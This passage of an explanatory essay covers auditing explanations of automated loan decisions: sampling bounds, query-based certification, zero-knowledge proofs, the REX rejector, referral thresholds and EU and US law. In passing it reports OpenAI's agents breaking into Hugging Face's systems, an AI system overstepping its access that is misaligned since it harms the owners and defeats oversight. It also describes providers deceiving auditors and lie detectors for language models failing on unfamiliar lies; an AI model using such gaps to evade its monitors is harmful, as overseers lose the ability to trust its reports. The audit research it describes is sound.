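Averaging the local losses would be simpler, but it might not distinguish a lender that gives everyone a mediocre explanation from one that gives a few people terrible explanations.

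For the small lender, the check is easy. A quarter of all applicants have a past default and no collateral, so a sample of 100 contains about 25 of them. If the letter's rule had exceptions in 10 percent of cases, all 25 decisions would match it only about 7 percent of the time. A rule with ten independent, evenly split conditions is much harder to check, because the auditor would need about 25,600 applications to find 25 that satisfy it.

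An auditor who sees only one or two cases per region may be unable to measure explainability loss, even if she combines evidence from thousands of regions. Suppose each explanation at one lender is wrong in 10 percent of the cases in its region. At another lender, half the explanations are perfect and half are wrong in 20 percent of cases. With a threshold of 15 percent, the explainability loss is 0 at the first lender and 1/2 at the second. But an auditor who sees one case per region finds errors in 10 percent of cases at both lenders, however many regions she samples. To tell the lenders apart, she needs several cases from the same region. Two errors in a pair of such cases occur 1 percent of the time at the first lender and 2 percent at the second.

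The proof of the lower bound generalises this trick. The more precise an estimate the auditor wants, the more cases per region she can see without being able to tell two such systems apart. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest local mass of any explanation, meaning the smallest share of all cases that a region contains. Let $\epsilon_1$ be her tolerance around the threshold, $\epsilon_2$ her tolerance around the final share, and $\epsilon$ the larger of the two. For any auditing method there is a model and a set of explanations for which she gets a wrong estimate with probability at least 1/3 if her number of cases is no more than

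$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. As $\epsilon$ gets smaller, the exponent approaches 1 and the requirement grows roughly as $1/\lambda$. The exponent is slightly below 1 because coincidences help a little. With a million equally likely regions, two cases from the same region typically turn up after about 1,250 random draws, but ten cases from the same region take more than a million.

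Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a method that always succeeds with enough data. It splits the sample in two, takes the explanations from one part, and tests each on the cases from the other part that fall in its region. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs at most

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

cases. The first term covers the number of explanations to test. The second is the number of cases needed to measure one explanation's loss, divided by the smallest chance that a random case falls in its region. This also grows as $1/\lambda$, so the size of the regions largely determines whether an audit of this kind is feasible.

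The lower bound is a worst-case result, showing that some system defeats any given auditor, not that every system does. The researchers also stress that passing the audit is weak evidence of honesty, because an explanation can match the model throughout its region and still mislead. Alice's letter could therefore pass the audit even if it misled her.

### Three nested spheres

The region an explanation covers can be tiny even when the model is simple. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg imagine data on three nested spheres of almost the same size, with a third of the cases on each. The model gives one answer on the inner and outer spheres and the opposite answer on the middle one. An explanation consists of a ball around the person's data point and a flat boundary that separates the two answers inside the ball, which is roughly what LIME and gradient methods provide.

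For anyone on the outer sphere, every such explanation has either a local loss of at least 1/6 or a local mass of at most $3^{1-d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. If the ball contains more than that share of the data, it must cover a wide cap of at least one sphere, extending 60 degrees or more from the cap's centre. Most points in the cap have a near neighbour on the next sphere with the opposite answer. Because the spheres curve, a flat boundary can separate only a few of these pairs, so it gets at least a third of the points in this part of the ball wrong. This part contains at least half of the ball's points, so the local loss is at least 1/6. A smaller ball can avoid this loss, but in high dimensions it contains almost no data.

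With 20 features, $3^{-19}$ is about one in 1.16 billion. To expect even one case in the region, an auditor would need more than a billion random cases, which is more applicants than any lender has. Even then, one case would not be enough to estimate the loss.

The proof assumes at least five features. With five, the limit on the local mass is one in 81, and with ten it is one in 19,683. Real data may vary in far fewer independent ways than it has features, and a real model's boundary may be flatter than a sphere. The example therefore shows that nobody should assume, before measuring the regions, that a loan model with 20 features can be audited, but it doesn't show that such an audit is impossible.

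Outsiders can still realistically audit explanations of decisions based on tables with few features, if each explanation covers many people. Anchors is a good candidate, since outsiders could probably find many borrowers who satisfy a one-condition rule such as a FICO score of 649 or less. With photographs, the inputs that an explanation covers are largely unrealistic composites, so waiting for natural examples is hopeless.

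### What more access allows an auditor to verify

These limits apply to an auditor who waits for random cases. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares black-box and white-box access, and adds "outside-the-box" access to materials such as training data, documentation and internal tests. The table compares the forms of access most relevant to a single explanation.

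| What the auditor gets | What she can verify | Main cost | What the provider reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random decisions with their explanations | Whether each explanation fits similar real cases | Enormous samples if regions are small | Other applicants' records and results |
| Answers to inputs she chooses | Whether an explanation holds around one person | Often hundreds or thousands of queries per explanation | Behaviour that could help someone copy the model |
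| Weights and internal activity | How the supplied model computes its answers | Expertise, computing power and secure premises | Trade secrets and possibly personal data |
| A cryptographic proof | That a fixed model and a stated method produced the explanation | Minutes of computing per explanation, even for small models | The decision, the explanation and the model's general design |

An auditor who can choose a model's inputs can create cases in a region instead of waiting for them to occur there. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) look for the largest box around a person's data in which an explanation stays accurate to a chosen standard. They query the model at random points in a box, enlarge the box if every point meets the standard, and shrink it if any point fails. More elaborate versions of the method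 concentrate queries around the points where the explanation has been least accurate so far. In an artificial test with 1,000 features, three versions found a half-width of 0.0009 to 0.001 for a box whose correct half-width was 0.001. They used at most 10,000 queries per box and took between 0.6 and 14 seconds.

The guarantee is probabilistic. If an explanation fails in 1 percent of a box, 500 random queries have a more than 99 percent chance of finding a failure. If it fails in one part in a million, 10,000 queries have only about a 1 percent chance. The number of queries required depends on how common failures are within the box, not on how many real people are in it. For the nested spheres, an auditor could therefore quickly confirm that a local explanation is accurate, but only for a region with almost nobody in it, using inputs that may not resemble real applications.

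Bordt and colleagues object that an auditor who can test the model usually doesn't need explanations and would do better to test the decisions directly. If she suspects gender discrimination, she can change the gender in Alice's file and see whether the decision changes. This is a good argument about auditors, but Alice still needs to be told why she was refused, and somebody should check that the reason she was given is true.

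According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), black-box access is the minimum for a useful audit, partly because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. The results do so only if the provider uses the same model for the auditor as for everyone else. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyses a platform that shows its auditor a different model. This deception is easier if the platform receives all the queries before answering any. The auditor can compare the answers with what she already knows about the subject, but this works only if the provider doesn't know exactly what she knows. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) aims to relax that condition by using cryptography to hide her queries. A simpler check is to resubmit the files of real applicants whose results she has already collected.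 The provider then has to explain any differences.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much internal access helps to detect this kind of dishonesty. They trained 1,500 small classifiers with five features each, and created false responses by pairing some queries with the classifier's response to a different input. They then used a second network to identify the false responses. Given only yes-or-no answers, it did no better than guessing, however much data or computing power it had. On average, access to the classifier's raw score raised the probability of ranking a false response above an honest one by 0.08, the last hidden layer added 0.06, and the first hidden layer added 0.05. Together, these brought the probability to about 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection.

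Other audits need different resources. When Goyal and colleagues estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, more queries and a larger analysing network reduced the error by up to 0.10, while internal access reduced it by 0.03 at most. For detecting lies by language models, access to one hidden layer with 100 transcripts gave slightly better average performance than 3,000 transcripts without access to any hidden layers (0.92 against 0.90). But even with full access and the most data, average performance fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies absent from the detector's training data. A regulator should therefore decide what an audit is for before negotiating access, and shouldn't expect a detector trained on known kinds of lies to catch new ones.

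An auditor with the weights can run explanation tools herself, with her own settings, and compare the results with the letters that applicants received. She can also distinguish the two lenders that check income and credit in different orders, which she couldn't do with any number of queries. But having the weights doesn't make the smallest sufficient reason easier to compute in the worst case, and she can't tell from them which model decided a particular application last year.

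Companies often refuse or restrict this access. *Access Denied* (2025) reports that insufficient access is the main weakness of algorithm audits and causes many disputes about auditors' methods. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

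### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

Cryptography can let outsiders check some of a provider's claims while the model stays secret. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives the example of someone who proves she qualifies for a benefit by showing that her income is below $30,000, without disclosing the exact amount.

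*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to LIME. The lender publishes a commitment to its model's weights, a short string that reveals nothing about them but that no other set of weights would match. It can commit to LIME's settings in the same way. For each decision, the lender sends the applicant the result, the explanation, and a proof that the committed model produced the outputs LIME used and that the fitted explanation is very close to the best one for those outputs. The applicant and the lender each contribute a random number, and the two numbers together determine which altered applications LIME tests, so the lender can't keep drawing new samples until it gets a convenient explanation.

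Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three data sets with 14 to 23 features. Their neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and LIME used 300 altered inputs per explanation. A proof took up to about a minute and a half to produce on a server with 64 processors, but only about 0.12 seconds to check, and was no larger than 13 kilobytes. A variant that first looks for the nearest point with the opposite decision took almost five minutes. These times and proof sizes are acceptable for a loan decision, but the networks were tiny, so the results don't show that the method is practical for a language model.

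Such a proof shows an applicant that the lender did not switch models or alter the explanation, but not that the explanation is good. The lender could have trained its model from the start to produce innocent-looking explanations, and *ExpProof* cannot detect this. Ruling it out would require a proof of how the lender trained the model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* cites work from 2023 that provides proofs of fair training, but only for decision trees.

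A more ordinary problem is that a lender can choose settings that produce misleading explanations. If LIME covers a very wide region and can report only one feature, it would give our applicant's income as the reason for her refusal, even though her income was sufficient. A lender that committed to those settings could attach a valid proof to every letter like this. The commitment prevents it from changing the settings for each applicant, but someone else has to decide whether they are reasonable. A regulator could prescribe the settings, along with the rule for choosing among counterfactuals. It could also require lenders to use jointly chosen random numbers to select the altered applications that test each letter, so that no lender could raise its scores by picking easy tests.

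## Using scores to refer, withhold or justify decisions

A lender that has tested its score still has to decide what to do when the score is low. The most direct response is to withhold the model's decision and have a person decide instead. In a field of computer science called "learning to reject", models already abstain when a prediction is uncertain or a case differs greatly from the training data. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, propose that a model should also abstain when it can't provide a satisfactory explanation. They call their method REX, short for "rejector of low-quality explanations".

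### How REX decides what to withhold

REX adds a third component to the usual two. The predictor makes the decision, such as a loan refusal. The explainer, which is KernelSHAP in the main experiments, produces a feature attribution. The rejector then estimates the quality of the explanation, and the applicant receives the decision only if the estimate reaches a threshold:

$$m(x) = \begin{cases} \text{withhold} & \text{if } \phi(x) < \tau \\ \big(f(x),\, e(x)\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

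Here $f(x)$ is the decision, $e(x)$ is the explanation, $\phi(x)$ is the rejector's estimate and $\tau$ is the threshold.

The rejector's inputs are the attributions and two measurements of them, stability and faithfulness. To measure stability, REX runs the explainer ten times on the same decision and averages the correlations between the results. To measure faithfulness, it uses two removal tests. Changing features with zero attribution should barely affect the output, and changing the others should affect it a lot. REX puts both test results on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes their harmonic mean, which stays low if either result is low. An explanation that scores 0.9 on the first test and 0.3 on the second gets 0.45, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.6.

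The rejector is a simple classifier that learns to predict whether an explanation is good or bad from a sample of labelled explanations. Stradiotti and colleagues intend the labels to combine measurements like these with the judgement of subject experts. The experts can also mark particular attributions as wrong, and REX uses these marks to create extra training examples. It takes a bad explanation, slightly changes the attributions that the expert accepted, and keeps the label "bad", since those attributions weren't the problem. The extra examples improved the results by only about 2 percent.

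### How well REX finds poor explanations

The researchers tested REX on two medical datasets and three standard benchmarks. They report the AUROC (also called the AUC), which here measures how often a good explanation scores higher than a bad one. In the main tests it ranged from 0.67 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. In a second round, a language model helped produce the labels.

| Data | REX, labels from fixed rules | REX, labels partly from a language model | Model confidence, labels partly from a language model |
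|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer surgery | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Sleep or waking | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Celebrity photographs | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Census income | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

The highest figures are less impressive than they look because of how the researchers made the labels. They labelled an explanation good if it was plausible and was not among the 10 percent least faithful or the 10 percent least stable. They simulated plausibility by listing features that should or should not matter and checking whether the attributions agreed with more than half of the list. The rejector received the attributions, faithfulness and stability, which together determined the label, so it only had to learn a fixed rule from examples. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged plausibility instead, the AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.70 on the reoffending data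 and from 0.94 to 0.71 on the census data, though it rose on both medical datasets.

The predictor in all five tests was also a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Anyone with the weights can calculate each feature's contribution directly, so there is little need for a sampling tool such as KernelSHAP, or for a second tool to catch its mistakes. An institution would want REX for models that nobody can read this way, and these tests provide little evidence about how it performs on them.

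Another experiment avoids both problems. The researchers trained an ensemble of 50 small decision trees to predict whether a football shot would lead to a goal, using five features such as the distance to the goal. They recruited 175 people who watch and play football, and collected five ratings for each of 1,050 explanations. REX reached an AUROC of 0.64, significantly better than the other methods, which scored between 0.39 and 0.53. At that score, REX would still rank a bad explanation above a good one about a third of the time.

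Even 0.64 may be optimistic for everyday use, because the researchers removed explanations on which the raters strongly disagreed, leaving 718. A working system would have to handle the disputed ones too. The ratings also measure plausibility, since people rated how consistent each explanation was with how they would have explained the prediction themselves. If the model had relied on something odd, as the boat classifier relied on water, a faithful explanation would probably have earned a low rating.

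### Model confidence as a substitute

Labelled explanations are expensive, and REX trained on 800 of them for four of the five datasets. Many models already report a confidence score, so a lender might prefer to refer the decisions with the lowest confidence and hope that these are also the worst explained.

Stradiotti and colleagues tested confidence as a substitute, and it performed badly. With labels from fixed rules, its AUROC was 0.62 on the breast cancer data, 0.58 on the census data and 0.24 on the sleep data. With the football ratings, it was 0.46, which is no better than guessing. A model can be very confident for a bad reason, such as a learned shortcut that usually works.

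On the sleep data, the most confident predictions tended to have the worst explanations, giving confidence an AUROC of 0.24. A lender that unknowingly relied on such a score would do worse than referring decisions at random, because referring the least confident predictions would release most of the bad explanations. Reversing the ranking would give 0.76, almost as good as REX's 0.77, but nobody could know to reverse it without first labelling some explanations, which is the work that using confidence was supposed to avoid. The relationship between confidence and explanation quality also depends on the explanation tool. On the breast cancer data, switching from KernelSHAP to LIME lowered the AUROC for confidence from 0.62 to 0.47.

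Confidence remains useful for catching wrong predictions, which REX is not designed to do. An institution could refer a decision if it fails either test. This may lead to more referrals than the institution expects, because two nearly unrelated tests mostly select different cases. If each independently refers 15 percent of decisions, together they refer almost 28 percent.

### Choosing a threshold

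Suppose a lender makes 1,000 decisions, and 100 of them have poor explanations. It can't identify those 100 directly, so it refers the decisions with the lowest scores. The table gives invented results for three thresholds.

| Decisions referred to a person | Poorly explained decisions among them | Poorly explained decisions still released | Share of released decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
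| 50 | 35 | 65 of 950 | 6.8% |
| 150 | 70 | 30 of 850 | 3.5% |
| 300 | 88 | 12 of 700 | 1.7% |

Referring 150 decisions leaves 30 poor explanations among the 850 that the lender releases, or 3.5 percent. It also sends 80 well-explained decisions to a person unnecessarily. Doubling referrals to 300 catches only 18 more poor explanations, about one for every eight extra reviews. The extra reviews are worthwhile only if releasing a poor explanation is more than eight times as bad as doing a review and the reviewer can give the applicant a better explanation.

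These results assume a score that separates good explanations from poor ones quite well. Catching 70 of the 100 poor explanations with 150 referrals takes an AUROC of about 0.9, if the scores of good and poor explanations follow bell curves of the same width. With an AUROC of 0.64, as in the football test, 150 referrals would catch about 28. Poor explanations would then make up 8.5 percent of the released decisions, compared with 10 percent if the lender picked the 150 at random. A lender that reports only how many decisions it referred could therefore look careful even if its check does little to reduce the share of poor explanations it releases.

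Stradiotti and colleagues suggest two ways to set the threshold. An institution can refer as many decisions as its staff have time to review, or it can refer a share of decisions equal to the share of bad explanations in its labelled sample. Under the first rule, the number of poor explanations that reach applicants depends on the institution's budget. The second could overwhelm the staff, since between 27 and 60 percent of the explanations in the five datasets counted as bad. Neither rule accounts for how much harm a poor explanation does, which is probably greater for a refused mortgage than for a slightly lower credit limit.

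A lender can sometimes avoid a referral by trying another explanation tool first, because a low score may only mean that KernelSHAP did badly on that file. However, if the lender tries five tools and keeps the explanation with the highest score, it will sometimes pick one that scored well by chance. It should therefore score the chosen explanation again on altered applications it hasn't used before.

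### Who has to wait

When a lender refers a decision, the applicant has to wait. The delay may not matter much for a credit card, but a house buyer could lose the house. In a hospital, a clinician treating a patient with chest pain must act within minutes, so if the system withholds its recommendation, she has to decide without it. That helps only if she does better than the system in such cases.

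Referral may also make some groups wait more often than others. Scores might be lower for people with unusual files, such as recent immigrants with short credit histories. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 applicants belong to one group and 200 to another, and the lender refers 100 from the larger group and 50 from the smaller. The referral rates are 12.5 and 25 percent, so members of the smaller group wait twice as often.

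*Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) describes the 80 percent rule in American employment law, under which a hiring process looks discriminatory if one group's success rate is less than 80 percent of another's. For example, if an employer hires 50 percent of the men who apply and 20 percent of the women, the women's rate is only 40 percent of the men's. The rule wasn't written for loan referrals, but suppose an examiner applied it to them and counted an immediate decision as success. If the rates were 75 percent for the smaller group and 87.5 percent for the larger one, the ratio would be 86 percent and the lender would pass. An examiner should compare the referral rates instead, because they show that the smaller group is referred twice as often.

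Besides referral rates, the comparison needs the share of poor explanations among each group's released decisions. If 15 of the 30 poor explanations that the lender releases go to each group, they make up 2 percent of the larger group's released decisions and 10 percent of the smaller group's. Members of the smaller group would wait more often and receive poor explanations more often. Lowering the threshold for that group would reduce the waiting but release more poor explanations. The better remedy is to find out why the explanations fail for that group and fix the cause, which may require a different tool or model.

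A referral helps the applicant only if the reviewer explains the decision better than the system did. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), an article by the American law firm Debevoise, points out that a loan officer may not know all the factors behind her own decision to refuse a loan, or how much each mattered. A lender should therefore test some of its reviewers' letters as well. If the reviewer repeats the system's recommendation and adds a plausible reason, the referral has delayed the applicant's answer without improving the explanation.

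### Why a high score does not justify a decision

An institution might also cite a high score in defence of a decision. But a high score means only that someone can explain the decision well. Suppose a lender's model refused everyone from one ethnic group. The explanation would be short and perfectly faithful, and any reader could predict what the model would do next. The refusals would therefore get excellent scores on every measure described so far, even though they were unlawful.

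The REX experiments show that a label can easily confuse bad explanations with bad decisions. In the reoffending data, the researchers listed sex and race as features that should not matter. An explanation that gave weight to them was therefore likely to count as low-quality, even if it accurately described a model that used them. Withholding such a prediction may well be right, but a reviewer who sees only that the explanation was poor would not know to look for discrimination. An unfaithful explanation that left out race would also be more likely to pass. A lender should keep its explanation score separate from its tests for discrimination and record which of them caused a referral.

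### What European data protection law asks for

The lender may not be free to choose its own standard. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, she can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. These rules don't depend on how well the company can explain the decision, so a lender can't refuse her a review because her letter scored highly.

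Under Article 15, she can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled whether this includes an explanation of her own result in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, a phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The credit agency told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

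The court held that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The system's complexity doesn't excuse a failure to explain it. For a credit profile, the court said a national judge could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

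The ruling combines several views of explanation. The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, and because it must also be concise and intelligible, the recipient's understanding is part of the test. By allowing an answer about what would have changed the result, the court comes close to accepting an explanation based only on inputs and outputs. It did not have to consider the two lenders that give the same answers but check income and credit in different orders. A strict reading of "procedure actually applied" would require them to write different letters, but the passage about different data suggests that they could send the same one. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press summary of the ruling, says that the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how, but this doesn't settle whether the letters must differ.

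CK also wanted to check that the explanation was true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she would need the formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and a list of scores produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU didn't order the agency to give her all this. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not let trade secrets automatically defeat such requests. An applicant who can't verify her letter may therefore be able to have it verified by an authority or court with much better access to the information.

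A decision can still fall under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions when a person is involved. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the CJEU held in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. If a lender refers a poorly explained case to a reviewer who follows the credit score almost automatically, the rules probably still apply. They probably don't apply if the reviewer decides from the file without ever seeing the system's output.

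### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. *Article 86*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies when an organisation using a high-risk AI system (a "deployer") makes a decision based on the system's output. The person affected can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated. The trade association Leaseurope notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

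It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. On 27 July, an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) says this postponement applies only to Chapter III of the Act. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) delays the first three sections of that chapter until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus does not amend it. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) also says the general starting date has not changed.

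On paper, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the provisions that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. A lender could argue that its system won't count as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can demand an explanation under Article 86 before then. A refused applicant could reply that lawmakers changed many other dates but left this article's alone. The text of the Omnibus supports both arguments, and a court may have to choose between them.

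The amended Act covers a high-risk system that was already in use before the new starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must make the systems they use comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes, but private companies have no such deadline. On this wording, a bank that keeps an old credit model unchanged might never owe its customers an Article 86 explanation, though they would still have their rights under the GDPR. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR too, but White & Case reported after the Omnibus took effect that these were still under negotiation.

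### American credit notices

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse-action notice. Debevoise explains that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles the applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. A mortgage notice might list a low credit score, high debts relative to income and insufficient collateral, and add that the score was low because of two overdue accounts and heavy use of existing credit. Regulators can revise their guidance about the notices, but only Congress can abolish the notices, because the Act itself requires them.

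The firm distinguishes five kinds of explainability. Process explainability covers what people and the AI system each did, design explainability covers the system's purpose and main features, and data explainability covers the data behind the system and the decision. Model explainability requires an account of the internal mechanisms, while rationale explainability requires only the main factors behind the result. In the firm's view, the Act requires the main factors but not the internal mechanisms.

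Debevoise also says a language model's own account of its reasons is almost certainly inaccurate. The prediction tests by Mayne and colleagues suggest this claim is too strong. But some accounts in those tests were badly misleading, so a lender would be unwise to copy one into a notice without checking it.

### No minimum score

None of these laws sets a minimum explainability score or says how to calculate one. They also favour different kinds of reason.

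| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person can get | Closest match among the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated, with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied, in an intelligible form | Faithfulness and the reader's understanding; contrastive reasons may be enough |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on output from a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Main factors, with an account of what people did |
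| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit refusals | Specific reasons | Sufficient reasons or feature attributions |

Because of these differences, the same refusal may need a different explanation in each place. For the man with low income, a past default and no collateral, an American notice could truthfully give his low income as the only reason. But a European judge who asks how different data would have changed the result needs to know both of the changes the man would have to make. A lender that operates in both places should score its American and European letters separately.

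A legislator could set a minimum explainability score, which would be easy to enforce and would give companies a clear target. The 80 percent rule has served a similar purpose in American employment cases since the 1970s, although Kirat and colleagues note that lawyers and statisticians still dispute its relevance. But that rule relies on numbers anyone can count, the applicants and the hires, whereas a company could reach a minimum explainability score by changing the definition, the audience, the access or the comparison cases. Until there is an agreed way to set these, a regulator would do better to make companies publish their own pass mark and the choices behind it, and to fine those whose letters fail an independent test.

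### A record for each decision

Under any standard, a score is of little use to a court or an auditor unless the lender can show what the score measured. CK received information that did not match the assessment behind her refusal. A lender can avoid such a mismatch by making a record at the time of the decision and writing its letter from that record. The entry below shows what a record might look like for the refused applicant with sufficient income, a past default and no collateral. Its details are invented, and it assumes a larger model than the three-fact rule.

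| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version | Credit model 4.2, with the input data and output as they stood on the day; KernelSHAP with stored settings |
| Access | The testers chose the inputs and saw the outputs, but did not see the weights |
| Explanation | "You have a past default and no collateral. With a clean record or collateral, you would have got the loan." |
| Score with uncertainty | The letter correctly predicts 184 of 200 altered applications, or 92 percent (95 percent interval: 87 to 95). Always predicting refusal would be right for 61 percent. The pass mark, set before testing, is 85 percent |
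| Audience | First-time borrowers without technical knowledge |
| Route of appeal | A named credit officer who can reverse the refusal, then the data protection authority |

The version matters because companies update their models. If the applicant complains a year later and the lender tests the current model, the result may have nothing to do with the decision to refuse her. The lender therefore has to keep a working copy of the old model and the settings of the explanation tool. An auditor can use the entry on access to judge which conclusions the score supports. Here the testers saw only the model's outputs, so the record is not evidence of the order in which the model checked her file.

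The lender needs the rest of the entry to interpret the score of 92 percent. The lower end of the interval is above the pass mark, so the lender can release the letter. If predictions based on the letter had been correct for only 174 of the 200 applications, the score of 87 percent would still be above the pass mark, but the interval would extend below it, to about 82 percent. A cautious lender would then run more tests or refer the case.

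When the lender does refer a case, the record should include the referral, the reviewer's name, the reasons for the final decision, and whether the reviewer saw the system's recommendation. These details help to establish whether the decision was solely automated and to explain the system's role, as Article 86 requires. An auditor needs the whole record, but the applicant needs only the explanation and the route of appeal.

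Successful appeals can improve the score. If the credit officer finds that a letter gave the wrong reason, the lender can label that explanation as bad and use it to retrain the rejector. But people appeal mainly when they suspect a mistake and have time to pursue it, and a false but plausible explanation gives them no reason to suspect one, so the lender should also check a random sample of the letters that nobody disputes.
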